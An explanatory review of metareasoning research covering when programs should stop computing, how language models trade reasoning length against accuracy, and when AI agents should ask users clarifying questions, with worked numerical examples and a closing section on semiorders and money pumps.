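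Route planning produces the same pattern. Russell and Wefald's later program DTA*, which Prasangsit (1999) summarises, compares possible first moves by the shortest route that starts with each. Suppose the best first move leads to two routes with estimated lengths of 10, and the best rival move has an estimated length of 12. The estimates can only rise as the program looks further. Discovering that one route has a length of 20 doesn't change the choice, because the estimate for the other is still 10. The program will switch only if both estimates rise above 12. DTA* therefore starts with the route whose estimate is least likely to rise above 12, because if it stays below 12, examining the other route can't change the choice.

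The one-step rule can err only by stopping too soon. Hay, Russell and colleagues, in *Selecting Computations* (2012), proved that whenever a program following the rule keeps thinking, an ideal program would too. They also proved that the program is right to stop if it would also stop in every state that further computation could lead to. The example with X and Y does not meet this condition, because once X has turned out favourable, working out Y is worth 0.5.

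Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning to select computations* that the one-step rule is optimal when each computation improves the choice by less than the one before. But Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2024) observe in *Stop! Planner Time* that real planning algorithms rarely improve so smoothly. A robot's motion planner may make small improvements to a path for a while, then suddenly find a much better way round the other side of an obstacle.

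### Planning a whole series of computations

The full repair is to choose a plan for thinking, just as one would choose a plan for acting. Hay and colleagues call this a metalevel decision process. Its states are the results of the computations so far. In each state the program can either run another computation, which costs c, or stop and receive the expected utility of the option that now looks best. If N is the number of computations it runs before stopping, the ideal plan maximises

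E[expected utility of the best option at the end − cN].

The program can solve this by working backwards. If X is favourable, working out Y gains 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If X is unfavourable, the program should stop. Working out X is therefore worth half of 0.4, after subtracting 0.1 for the computation: (0.4 ÷ 2) − 0.1 = 0.1, the same figure as before.

Hay and colleagues proved that the average number of computations under the ideal plan is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. For X and Y, the bound is 0.25/0.1 = 2.5, and the actual average is 1.5. The bound holds only for the average, and on a single occasion an ideal program may use more computation than the decision is worth.

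In one example, a program must choose between two options. The first succeeds half the time. The second succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, which the program considers equally likely, and the program can simulate it repeatedly. If each simulation costs 0.005 and success has a utility of 1, the best plan is to keep simulating until successes and failures differ by two. Knowing the second option's true success rate would be worth about 0.083, which is less than the cost of 17 simulations. But in about one decision in 650, successes and failures are still equal after 16 simulations. The program then has the same beliefs it started with, and the cost of the first 16 is already spent, so if the first simulation was worth running, the seventeenth is too. A cap that kept the total cost below 0.083 would stop the program here, when it should continue.

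Other starting beliefs do cap the number of simulations. If the program initially treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, each simulation changes its estimate by less than the one before. Hay and colleagues proved that the ideal program then runs at most 1/(4c) − 3 simulations to compare this option with one of known value, which is 247 when c, the cost of a simulation, is 0.001. Beyond that point, a program following the one-step rule would stop in every later state, so their condition for trusting the rule holds.

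Solving the whole process is too slow for most problems, so Hay and colleagues proposed an approximation called the blinkered policy. It evaluates sequences of computations of any length, as long as every computation in a sequence concerns the same option. It handles X and Y perfectly because both concern B. In tests with 25 options, it clearly outperformed the one-step rule, which soon reached a state where no single computation could change its choice.

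The blinkered policy can still stop too early. Suppose A is worth 11 or 9 and B is worth 9.8 or 7, with equal chances. A's average of 10 is higher than anything B can be worth, and B's average of 8.4 is lower than anything A can be worth, so learning about either option alone never changes the choice. Yet if A is worth 9 and B is worth 9.8, the program should take B. At a cost of 0.1 per computation, checking A, and then checking B only if A turns out to be worth 9, gains an average of 0.05 after costs.

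Hay and colleagues also tried this approach in Go, on a small 9×9 board. The standard program chose which moves to simulate with a bandit rule that counts rewards earned during the search. Losing a simulated game does no harm, but this rule made the program run too few simulations of moves that looked bad. The modified program estimated an upper limit on the value of another simulation, stopped when this fell below a threshold, and saved its unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move and a threshold of one in a million, it won 64% of its games against the standard program.

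The threshold in the Go program represents the loss from using a simulation on the current move instead of saving it for a later one. Hay and colleagues doubted that anyone could calculate this loss accurately, so they tried several values for the threshold and kept the one that won most often. Stopping early helped most when the program had an intermediate number of simulations available. With few simulations, it led to badly chosen moves, and with very many, the simulations saved for later added little.

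### Learning when to stop

A program can also learn from experience when to stop thinking. The value of thinking is at least the value of a single computation followed by an immediate choice, and at most the value of perfect information. Both are fairly easy to calculate. Callaway and colleagues estimate the net benefit of continuing as a weighted average of quantities like these minus a multiple of the cost, and adjust the weights by trial and error.

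For X and Y, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is 0.25. With a cost multiplier of 1, the program starts thinking if the weight on the upper limit is above 0.4. It stops after an unfavourable X, because both limits are then 0, and continues after a favourable X, because both are then 0.5. The program therefore follows the ideal plan without computing it.

In one test, a program had to predict which of two outcomes was more likely, such as whether a share price would rise or fall. It gained 1 point if it was right and lost 1 if it was wrong. It could first gather up to 29 pieces of evidence, each of which deducted a set amount from its score. The learned rule came within about 5% of the ideal at every deduction size and did 20.3% better than the one-step rule on average. When the deduction was small, the best estimate of the value of more evidence depended mainly on the value of perfect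 information. Once the deduction reached 0.1 per piece, the one-step value alone was enough, because looking several steps ahead matters less when taking those steps would lower the score too much.

In another test, the program chose among two to five options and had to decide which to investigate. The learned rule averaged 0.654, compared with 0.660 for the ideal plan and 0.60 for the one-step rule. A program that ignored the penalty for thinking and always thought for as long as it could averaged 0.20.

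Budd and colleagues object that this method assumes exact knowledge of how each computation will change the program's beliefs, which nobody has for a practical planner. Their own system observes a planner working on many practice problems and learns to predict how good the planner's current plan is from features such as the time spent so far, the state of the search and the type of problem. It then learns when to stop planning and start acting. Because it learns from how complete runs turn out, it can wait through a period without progress if past runs suggest that a large improvement may follow.

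### Thinking about how long to think

Deciding whether to continue thinking also takes time. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a Mars rover planning its next move as a sandstorm approaches. The paper proves that finding the ideal division between planning and acting is at most polynomially harder than the planning problem, meaning that the extra work grows no faster than some fixed power of the original work. Because that problem is still harder, the rover would have to decide how to divide its time between planning and thinking about planning, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end. It might even have to run its planner to completion to predict what the planner would find, and by then it could no longer save time by stopping early.

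Lin and colleagues resort to looking one step ahead, and note that the rover repeats the calculation at every step, so it can reconsider later. This helps an agent that makes a long series of moves, but not a program that chooses once between A and B, because it will already have taken A by the time it could reconsider.

Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, answer the regress with a calculation so short that its own cost hardly matters. Suppose the quality of a program's answer after t seconds is 1 − e^(−kt), so that it rises quickly at first and then levels off, and each second of delay costs c. The program should stop when another moment of thought adds exactly as much quality as it costs, which gives

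t = ln(k/c)/k.

For k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the ideal time is 9.16 seconds and the net utility is 0.23. If c, the utility lost per second of delay, doubles, the ideal time drops to 2.23 seconds and the net utility to 0.02. If c is as large as k, the program should answer immediately. Horvitz and Breese allow a hundredth of a second for the calculation, which reduces the net utility by 0.0004 when c = 0.04.

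The possible gain also shrinks with each level. A program that always thought for five seconds would have a net utility of about 0.19 when c = 0.04. Finding the ideal time would therefore add only about 0.04, which equals the penalty for one second of thinking. Finding the best way to choose that time would add even less, so in this example the regress can safely end after one level. However, the formula depends on smoothly diminishing returns, and a planner that improves in jumps has no such simple stopping time.

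Another reply is that the designer can use learning to do the difficult analysis before the program has to act. Budd and colleagues note that a trained stopping rule takes very little time to consult. Callaway and colleagues tested theirs in an imaginary emergency, where a manager has to choose which slow simulations of a tornado to run before deciding which cities to evacuate. The rule was worth using even after they counted its running time, though it would not help with computations that take less time than the rule does. None of these replies finds the ideal amount of thought at every level, but a program only needs to get close enough that further improvement would not be worth the extra computation.

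### Language models that reason before they answer

A language model can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving its answer. It produces these in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token takes computing time. De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, trained models to write fewer of them when fewer would do. They gave each chain of thought a reward of

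log P(correct answer | question and chain) − log P(correct answer | question) − 0.1 × log(length of chain in tokens),

where P is the probability that the model itself gives to the answer. The first two terms measure how much the reasoning helps, and the third is the cost.

For each training question, the model wrote four reasoning chains. If a chain led to a wrong answer, the model tried again with the correct answer as a hint. De Sabbata and colleagues then kept the highest-reward chain that reached the correct answer for each question, trained the model on the chains they had kept, and repeated the process. The questions covered school science, common sense, arithmetic word problems and logical deduction.

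The baselines were the untrained models, prompted with a few worked examples, and STaR, an earlier method that also trains a model on its own successful chains of reasoning but does not reward brevity. The table gives average accuracy and average reasoning length.

| Model | Worked examples only | STaR | Metareasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 56.6%, 194 tokens | 63.2%, 157 tokens | 64.7%, 123 tokens |
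| Llama-3-8B | 63.7%, 148 tokens | 63.9%, 120 tokens | 64.4%, 96 tokens |
| Mistral-7B | 57.5%, 183 tokens | 60.1%, 157 tokens | 60.5%, 114 tokens |

The new method used 20–27% fewer tokens than STaR and 36–37% fewer than the untrained models, with no loss of average accuracy. Without reasoning, the three models scored between 50.7% and 55.5%, so some reasoning was clearly worthwhile. De Sabbata and colleagues divided the test questions into 4,412 easy ones, which Phi-2 could answer without reasoning, and 2,700 hard ones. Every model wrote less on the easy questions under every method, including those with no reward for brevity. This was partly because the worked examples used longer reasoning for harder questions.

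The amount of reasoning therefore depends partly on how difficult a question is, but not on how much the answer matters, because the reward contains nothing like the S in the ventilator example. Suppose that a chain of 80 tokens gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 and a chain of 200 tokens gives it 0.9. The longer chain gets the higher reward, by about 0.03, whether the question comes from a pub quiz or concerns the dose of a dangerous drug. For the quiz, 120 extra tokens may be too many for such a small gain in accuracy, while for the drug even thousands might be well worth using.

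Because it uses logarithms, the reward also doesn't match the value of the decision. Raising the probability of the correct answer from 0.01 to 0.5 adds 3.9 to the reward, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.99 adds only 0.68, although both increase the chance of a correct answer by 0.49. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) shows that the amount of information a computation provides equals its one-step value for the decision when losses are logarithmic, but not for decision losses in general. In their tests, De Sabbata and colleagues had the models choose the most likely token at every step. Such a model will already give an answer that has a probability of 0.6, so reasoning that raises the probability to 0.9 earns a reward of 0.41 without changing the answer. Metareasoning should avoid this kind of computation.

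The cost term does not measure the real cost of computing either. De Sabbata and colleagues chose the factor of 0.1 to bring costs and benefits to a similar scale, and report that small changes to it made little difference. Under this rule, doubling the length of a chain is justified whenever it raises the probability of the correct answer by about 7% of its current value, for example from 0.5 to 0.536. A rise from 0.01 to 0.0107 also justifies doubling the length, though so small a gain is hardly worth having. And because the cost term is logarithmic, the hundredth token adds about a hundred times as much to the penalty as the ten-thousandth, although the computer does at least as much work for the later one. The penalty per extra token is therefore weakest in very long chains, where there is most to save. The chains in these experiments averaged under 200 tokens, so the savings are poor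 evidence about models that reason for thousands of tokens.

A question can also be so difficult that more thought won't help. If a model has a 5% chance of answering correctly however long it reasons, further reasoning has no value, and it should answer at once or give up. A model that reasons longer on harder questions will instead keep going. The training data could not correct this because they contained only chains of reasoning that ended in a correct answer, so they included no examples where giving up early was best.

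A stopping rule based on the value of the decision would multiply the expected improvement in accuracy by how much more a correct answer is worth than a wrong one, and stop the model when the result is less than the cost of more reasoning. Suppose that another 500 tokens would cost half a cent and raise the chance of a correct answer from 92% to 93%. If a correct answer is worth a cent more than a wrong one, the extra reasoning gains a hundredth of a cent and the model should stop. If it is worth $100 more, the extra reasoning gains a dollar and the model should continue, even though the question is no harder.

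An operator with a fixed amount of computing for many questions could value a token the way the Go program valued a simulation, by how much it would help if used on another question instead. But the operator would also need to estimate how much each answer matters. Benchmark accuracy can't provide that estimate, because it counts every question equally.

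## A language-model agent deciding whether to ask its user

Someone who tells an assistant to "book a flight to London" hasn't said how much she wants to spend, when she wants to leave or whether she minds changing planes. An agent, here meaning a language model that can search, book and buy on a user's behalf, can't discover these preferences by thinking for longer, so it has to guess or ask. Each question takes the user's time and attention. The effort of deciding now falls on her, and she may have handed over the task to avoid such questions.

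*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for this choice called clarify-or-commit. At each turn, the agent asks another question only if the estimated value of the information exceeds the burden on the user. Otherwise, it commits to an action. This rule takes account of how much a correct choice is worth, unlike De Sabbata and colleagues' reward for short reasoning.

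### Choosing a question

The agent starts with a list of things the user might want, and the language model gives each one a probability. The agent uses these probabilities to calculate the expected utility of its best action. For each of a few candidate questions, the model predicts how a user with each possible goal would reply. The model then re-estimates the probabilities given each possible reply, and the agent calculates the expected utility its best action would then have. The estimated value of a question is the average of these utilities over the possible replies, minus the expected utility of acting now.

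The agent subtracts the burden on the user from each question's value to get its net value. It asks the question with the highest net value, updates its beliefs on the user's actual reply and repeats the calculation. It commits to a decision when no question has a net value above zero or it reaches a preset limit on questions. To keep the calculation manageable, it asks only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

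Suppose the agent gives a 50% chance that the traveller wants the cheapest flight, 30% that she wants a direct one and 20% that she wants the earliest. The right flight is worth 10 and any other is worth nothing, so booking the cheapest now has an expected utility of 5. If the agent asks whether price matters most, there is a 50% chance that she says yes and it can book a flight worth 10. If she says no, the direct flight becomes 60% likely to be right and has an expected utility of 6. Asking therefore raises the expected utility from 5 to 8, so the question is worth 3. Asking whether she needs the earliest flight is worth 2, and asking whether she prefers a window seat is worth nothing, because her answer wouldn't change the flight. If each question reduces utility by 0.5, the agent asks about price. If she says no, asking about the earliest flight is worth 4, so the agent asks that too.

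The agent estimates the value of each question as if it would act immediately after the reply. It can therefore stop asking too early when two replies together would change its choice but neither would alone. The one-step rules for computation have the same problem.

### Why confidence is the wrong quantity

More commonly, the agent keeps asking questions until the model's confidence in its best guess reaches a threshold, such as 90%.

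Suppose an agent is 80% sure which booking the user wants. The user's answer would make it certain, but asking lowers utility by 0.5. If the right booking is worth 10 and a wrong one 0, the answer raises expected utility from 8 to 10. This gain of 2 is more than the 0.5 lost by asking, so the agent should ask. If the right booking is worth only 1, the answer raises expected utility from 0.8 to 1. This gain of 0.2 is less than 0.5, so the agent should book without asking. An agent that asks whenever it is less than 90% sure would ask in both cases.

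More generally, let p be the agent's confidence, c the cost of a question, and L the difference in utility between the right action and the wrong one. A question that settles the matter is worth (1 − p)L, so the agent should ask when

p < 1 − c/L.

If the burden of a question, c, is 0.5, the correct confidence threshold is 95% when the stakes, L, are 10 and 50% when L is 1. A confidence level that suits one combination of c and L will be wrong for others.

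Low confidence may also matter very little. If the user's favourite of two flights is worth 10 to her and the other 9.8, an agent that can't tell which she prefers is only 50% confident, but asking her is worth just 0.1 because it removes a 50% chance of losing 0.2. An agent that is 95% confident should still ask if the right booking is worth 10 and a wrong one −40. Asking then removes a 5% chance of losing 50, which is worth 2.5.

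### Results on four tasks

Dong and colleagues tested the rule with two language models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on four tasks. In the first, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals by asking yes-or-no questions, and a correct guess was worth 1. In the second, it had to choose among 15 diseases using records of real doctor-patient conversations, and a correct diagnosis was worth 10. In the third, it had to predict which of three flights a user would prefer, given five of the user's earlier choices. The fourth was an online shopping benchmark with details such as size and colour removed from the requests.

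They compared the rule with agents that asked nothing, asked a fixed number of questions, decided for themselves when they knew enough, or used a confidence threshold. By their count, the rule matched or beat the best of these in 18 of 20 conditions. The comparison is demanding because they tried several question counts and confidence thresholds in each condition and used the best of each. The rule needed no such tuning, but they did have to supply the utilities and the penalty for asking a question.

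The rule worked best on the flight task. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, the agent asked 1.5 questions on average and earned a reward of 0.36, the same as an agent that always asked four.

The rule's largest lead over a confidence threshold overstates its advantage. On the animal and medical tasks together, again with 0.01 deducted per question, GPT-4.1 scored 14.14 with the rule and 11.49 with the best confidence threshold. The published accuracies show that each score is the total for ten animal games and one diagnosis, minus the deductions for questions. An agent that always asked 20 questions about the animal and 10 about the disease scored higher than both, at 14.40. With such a small deduction, almost any useful question is worth asking, and the confidence threshold did badly because it stopped too soon. When the deduction was 0.05 per question, the score of the agent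 that always asked 20 and 10 questions fell to 6.00, while the rule scored 9.07 and the best fixed number of questions scored 8.30.

Dong and colleagues use two conversations to illustrate how stakes affect when an agent stops asking questions. In an animal guessing game, the agent stopped after eight questions, when it was 55% confident and the value of another question did not exceed the burden of asking it. It correctly guessed an alpaca. With a 90% confidence threshold, it would have continued until question 17. In a medical case, the agent reached 90% confidence after nine questions, but its diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome was wrong. It continued because the estimated value of another question was still 0.70, and after question 13 it changed the diagnosis to constipation.

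The averages for GPT-4.1 don't follow this pattern. It asked more questions with the rule than with the 90% threshold in both tasks. In the animal game, it averaged about 11.5 questions with the rule and 8.5 with the threshold, and raising the penalty for asking from 0.01 to 0.05 reduced the average with the rule by only 0.3. Gemini's results were closer to the theory's prediction. The same increase in the penalty halved its questions about animals, from 8.5 to 4.2, but reduced its questions about diseases only from 7.6 to 7.0.

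In a further test, Gemini played the combined game at five different costs.

| Cost per question | Best alternative | Its score | Score with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% confidence | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 90% confidence | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 50% confidence | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | No questions | 0 | −0.96 |

The negative score in the last row suggests that the agent overestimated what its questions were worth. If its estimates were accurate, every question it asked would gain more on average than it cost, so in the long run the agent would do at least as well as one that asked nothing. At a cost of 0.01, overestimating does little harm because most of the questions are worth asking anyway.

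### A limit on interruptions

A simpler way to protect the user is to limit how many questions the agent may ask. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) call this limit an interruption budget in *Ask Less, Ask Better*. They tested eight language models on retail, airline, telecom and shopping tasks. Another model played the user, who started with a general request and gave details only when asked.

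Zhang and colleagues also measured how much of the user's attention the questions took. Each question added one unit, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to another if it was not worth asking. A language model judged how readable each question was and whether it was worth asking. It rated a question's value as high only if the task required the answer, the user could supply it, and the agent could not find it in the conversation or with its tools. Human annotators also compared conversations that contained the same number of questions. When they found one more tiring than the other, their choice matched this measure 75% of the time.

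Agents limited to one, two or three questions used 73%, 52% and 36% less of the user's attention than agents with no limit. They kept 49%, 71% and 80% of the reward that unlimited asking added over asking nothing, so most of the gain came from the first two questions. On a 100-point reward scale, questions after the third added only 1.8 points per unit of attention, compared with an average of 3.5 for all questions. A user who would give up more than about two points to save a unit of attention is therefore better off limiting the number of questions.

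Zhang and colleagues then gave some agents a check adapted from Dong and colleagues' rule. Before a question went to the user, the model listed up to five interpretations of what the user needed, gave each a probability, proposed up to four questions and predicted the replies. A question passed if the predicted replies would raise the probability of the most likely interpretation by more than about 0.27 on average. Otherwise the agent had to use a better question or proceed without asking.

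Three GPT models worked under the same budgets with and without the gate, and asked almost the same number of questions either way. The judge rated the questions they asked with the gate 8.8 points lower out of 100, and their reward was 4.5 points lower with it. In an earlier run, also with three GPT models, the gate's estimates were uncorrelated with the judged value of the questions it approved (rank correlation 0.00).

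Zhang and colleagues caution that their test does not evaluate the original method in its original setting. Their gate measured the gain in probability, not in reward, so it left out the stakes that distinguish Dong and colleagues' rule from a confidence threshold. The figure of 0.27 also did not measure the burden of a question in the same units. The zero correlation was calculated only from approved questions, and this restriction tends to weaken any relationship, although 82% of the estimates were above the threshold. The lower reward is harder to dismiss, because it came from the tasks' own scoring and did not depend on the judge.

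The gate also didn't account for other ways of getting the answer. If an agent can easily look up an order number, asking the user for it adds almost no information, however uncertain the agent is. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a review that kept a record of the user's earlier replies and blocked questions whose answers the agent already had or could look up. Under the same budgets, this removed 20% of the questions that the judge scored at 4 or below out of 10, but only 5% of those it scored at 8 or above. In the shopping tasks, the review wrongly treated the options on a product page, such as the available waist sizes, as the shopper's preferences.

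### When the error is larger than the threshold

Suppose an agent considers five questions, none of which is worth anything, and its estimates of their value have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. If asking a question reduces utility by 0.05, each question has a 40% chance of looking worth asking, and there is a 92% chance that at least one does. The agent picks the question with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest error. If it makes fresh errors at every turn, it will ask 12 worthless questions on average before it stops, and lose 0.6 in utility. If asking reduces utility by 0.5 instead, the chance of asking a worthless question falls to 3%. Estimates with errors of this size are therefore accurate enough only when the threshold for asking is large.

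Some of the error comes from how the model updates its beliefs. Suppose it is 80% sure of the right booking, which is worth 10, and considers asking about an irrelevant detail. It estimates that it would be 85% sure after either reply, so the question appears to be worth 0.5 when it is worth nothing. An agent that met Skyrms's self-trust condition could not make this mistake, because its present probability would equal the average of the probabilities it expected to have after the replies. A language model that estimates each probability separately may not meet this condition. The agent can correct for this by averaging the probabilities it would have after each reply, here 85%, and using that average in place of its original 80%. The irrelevant question then has a value of zero.

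When the stakes are higher, the same error in an agent's probability causes a larger error in its estimate of the value of asking. If an agent should be 80% sure of a booking worth 10 but reports 97%, it estimates the value of asking at 0.3 instead of 2. If asking lowers the payoff by 0.5, the agent will book without asking when it should have asked. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, where a correct answer was worth ten times as much.

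An agent that knows its estimates are noisy should adjust them toward the average. Suppose questions in a task are worth 0.3 on average with a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, and both are normally distributed. Only a fifth of the variation in the estimates then reflects real differences between questions. If the agent estimates that a question is worth 0.8, its best guess of the true value is 0.3 plus a fifth of the difference between 0.8 and 0.3, or 0.4. If a question must be worth more than 0.5 to justify asking, the agent should not ask this one, even though its raw estimate is well above 0.5.

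If the estimates are unrelated to the true values, the best guess for every question is the average. The agent then does best with an interruption budget, which is a rule fixed in advance, such as asking two questions because the second is usually worth the interruption and the third usually isn't. The budget can still reflect the real burden of asking, but the designer weighs that burden against the average gain from past questions instead of estimating the gain from each new one. The right budget also depends on the model. When Zhang and colleagues counted a unit of attention as equal to three points of reward, the three models that asked most efficiently did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one.

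### Facts that matter and facts that only sound important

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark that tests whether agents can tell which facts are worth asking about. It is built from 43 planning problems, such as routing vehicles and scheduling staff. The agent receives a request and incomplete records, while a simulated user holds facts the records lack. Because these are mathematical problems, a solver can find the best plan with and without each fact.

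Each plan has a loss between 0 and 1. The best plan has a loss of 0, and a plan that breaks a constraint has a loss of 1. Otherwise the loss is the proportion by which the plan falls short of the best one. Tang and colleagues define the regret from not knowing a fact as

regret = minimum over plans of max(loss if the fact holds, loss if it does not).

Regret is the loss the agent might still suffer after choosing the safest plan. In one problem, a vehicle's recorded deadline for returning to its depot is 11:40, but today it must be back by 10:00. A plan that meets the 10:00 deadline works in either case, but is 35% longer than necessary if the 11:40 deadline applies. The regret is therefore 0.35.

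For many such facts, the benchmark includes a control, called a twin, that has the same form but doesn't change the best plan. Here, the twin is that a second vehicle must be back by 10:40. It sounds just as important, but its regret is zero. An agent that asks about every vehicle will learn both facts, while one that reasons about its plan should ask about the first vehicle.

A fact can change the outcome without being worth knowing. In a candy-blending problem, the true price of glucose syrup reduces the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so the regret from not knowing it is zero. The true price of maltose does change the best blend, and the regret from not knowing it is 0.093.

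Regret differs from the value of information because it measures the worst case and ignores probabilities. It is still an upper limit on the value of information, measured as a reduction in loss, because the safest plan already keeps the loss that low whether or not the fact holds. The value may be much lower. If there were only a 1% chance that the first vehicle had to return early, the agent could use the ordinary plan and expect to lose at most 0.01. A question may therefore not be worth the user's time even when the regret is positive, though it is always useless when the regret is zero.

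The regret also depends on what else the agent knows. Once it knows all the other hidden facts, the regret for the first vehicle's return time drops from 0.353 to 0.007, while the regret for a 25-minute limit on rides rises from zero to 0.141. Tang and colleagues therefore calculate the regret both with none of the other facts known and with all of them known, and require a twin to have zero regret in both cases.

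The four models tested were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol. Their first plans were infeasible on 5–28% of the problems when they received every fact at the start, and on 58–98% when they had to ask. GLM asked fewer than one question per problem. The other three learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered before submitting a plan, but also 32–41% of the twins.

On the 17 larger problems in the main set, those three models learned slightly more of the twins than of the relevant facts. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per problem there but learned only 37% of the relevant facts. Asking more questions would help little unless the models chose them better, and limiting the number of questions would not improve their choices. These results come from a single run of an unfinished project, so small differences between models mean little.

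The agents in this test chose their questions without calculating the value of information. Tang and colleagues suggest the solver could rank questions by regret. For each possible question, the agent would solve the problem under different answers and check whether the best plan changed. This would avoid much of the noise in a language model's estimates, but the agent would still have to think of the questions first. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in their shopping tasks, where agents with no limit on questions learned only 31% of the shopper's hidden requirements.

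### Training a model to ask

A model can learn from examples when to ask, instead of calculating the value of every question while it works. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) used a method called CIGAsk to train small language models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. One training question was "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?", and the table it referred to had figures for both 2018 and 2019. Before training, the model asked for more context, received only a restatement of the question and answered incorrectly. After training, it asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

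The model received a reward for the accuracy of its final answer and two further rewards for its questions. The first measured how useful each reply was:

log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it).

Li and colleagues calculated these probabilities with a frozen copy of the model, so the measure did not change as the model learned. When they used the model being trained instead, its accuracy score fell from 0.795 to 0.607.

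The second reward depended on whether the dataset labelled the request as ambiguous. The model gained 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and lost 0.3 for answering it without asking. It also lost 0.3 for asking about a clear request, but gained nothing for answering one directly. If q is the probability that a request is ambiguous, asking earns 0.3(2q − 1) on average and not asking earns −0.3q. On this reward alone, the model should ask whenever q is above one third. Replacing 0.3 with another amount throughout would not change this threshold.

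On questions about financial tables, the larger trained model asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones. When trained without the ambiguity reward, it asked about only 17% of the ambiguous requests. When trained without the reward for useful replies, it still asked about 76% of them, but its answers after asking were less accurate. Roughly, then, the ambiguity reward taught the model when to ask, and the reward for useful replies taught it what to ask.

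Even so, it would interrupt many users whose requests were clear. Only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so at the measured rates, the model would ask questions about roughly 140 ambiguous requests and 220 clear ones in every thousand. Whether that is too many depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Neither reward for asking accounts for that harm, so the model learns to ask as readily about a minor detail as about a figure that decides an investment. Li and colleagues also used a simulated user who knew the intended question and cooperated fully, so real users may find the model's questions less useful.

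### What OpenAI's guidelines say

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the default behaviours. The *Model Spec* (2024) made clarifying questions part of the model's normal style under a setting for interactive use, which developers could turn off. Turning it off makes sense when the output goes to another program, because nobody will answer the questions.

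thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* records that a later version of the spec combined the instructions to state assumptions and to ask clarifying questions when appropriate. For agents that act on a user's behalf, OpenAI (2025) adds that the model should work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate. This is close to the test of whether a reply could change the agent's choice. None of these passages gives a figure for the burden of a question or the loss from a mistake, so the model has to judge both.

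Stating an assumption can burden the user less than asking, provided the user can easily correct the result. Suppose an agent is 80% sure that an email should be formal, and changing the tone later would be a loss of 1 to the user. Writing the draft and mentioning the assumption leads to an average loss of 0.2, less than the 0.5 lost by asking. OpenAI gives an example of a misunderstanding in which a user asks an agent to "clean up my desktop" and it deletes all the files. If the files are worth 200 to the user and the agent can't recover them, a 1% chance of having misunderstood means an expected loss of 2 from going ahead, so the agent should ask. An agent that asks only when it is less than 90% confident would delete the files without asking.

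## A chooser that cannot tell close options apart

An agent that has stopped thinking and asking questions still has to choose. If it treats options whose values differ by at most ε as equally good, picking the worse option once loses at most ε. These losses can add up over a series of choices, and someone who knows ε can arrange the series so that they do.

The standard theory of preference assumes that indifference is transitive, so anyone indifferent between x and y, and between y and z, is also indifferent between x and z. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, developed a theory without this assumption. Dziewulski (2016), in *Eliciting the Just-Noticeable Difference*, retells Luce's thought experiment about two cups of coffee, one with n grains of sugar and the other with n + 1. Nobody can taste the difference, whatever n is, so a drinker is indifferent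 between any cup and one with a single extra grain. If indifference were transitive, she would also be indifferent between unsweetened coffee and coffee with any amount of sugar.

Luce called preferences of this kind a semiorder. In the simplest version, with a utility u and a fixed threshold ε,

x is preferred to y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + ε.

Suppose the drinker likes sweet coffee, each grain adds 0.02 to her utility, and ε is 1. She is indifferent between no sugar and 40 grains, and between 40 and 80 grains, because each gap is 0.8. But she prefers 80 grains to none, because that gap is 1.6.

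Three conditions also define a semiorder without using numbers. No option is preferred to itself. If w is preferred to x and y to z, then w is preferred to z or y is preferred to x. And if x is preferred to y and y to z, then for any fourth option w, either x is preferred to w or w is preferred to z. An agent with a fixed threshold ε meets the last condition because x and z are then more than 2ε apart in utility, so no option can be within ε of both. Dziewulski credits Scott and Suppes (1958) with proving the converse: an agent whose preferences over a finite set of options meet all three conditions behaves as if it had a utility and a fixed threshold.

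Such an agent can often rank two options that it can't tell apart directly. The drinker can't taste the difference between 40 and 80 grains, but the 80-grain cup tastes better to her than black coffee and the 40-grain cup doesn't, so she can infer that the 80-grain cup is better. Ranking options this way takes extra comparisons, which a threshold may save the agent from making.

### Paying to get back to the start

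Let ε be 1, and suppose that option a is worth 1.5, c is worth 0.75 and b is worth 0. The agent prefers a to b but is indifferent between a and c, and between c and b. It starts with a. A trader offers c in exchange, and the agent may accept because the loss of 0.75 is below its threshold. The trader then offers b for c, and the agent may accept for the same reason. The trader then offers to return a for a payment worth 0.3. Having a at that price is worth 1.2 more than having b, so the agent pays and ends up with the option it started with, having lost 0.3.

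The trader could have charged anything under 0.5, and more steps would allow a higher price. If the trader leads the agent down through k swaps that each lose ε, the agent will pay almost (k − 1)ε to return to the top. With ten swaps and ε = 1, that is almost 9.

The agent is indifferent between a and a minus 0.3, so it doesn't count giving up 0.3 in a single round as a loss. After four rounds it has given up 1.2, and by its own standard it would prefer to be back at the start.

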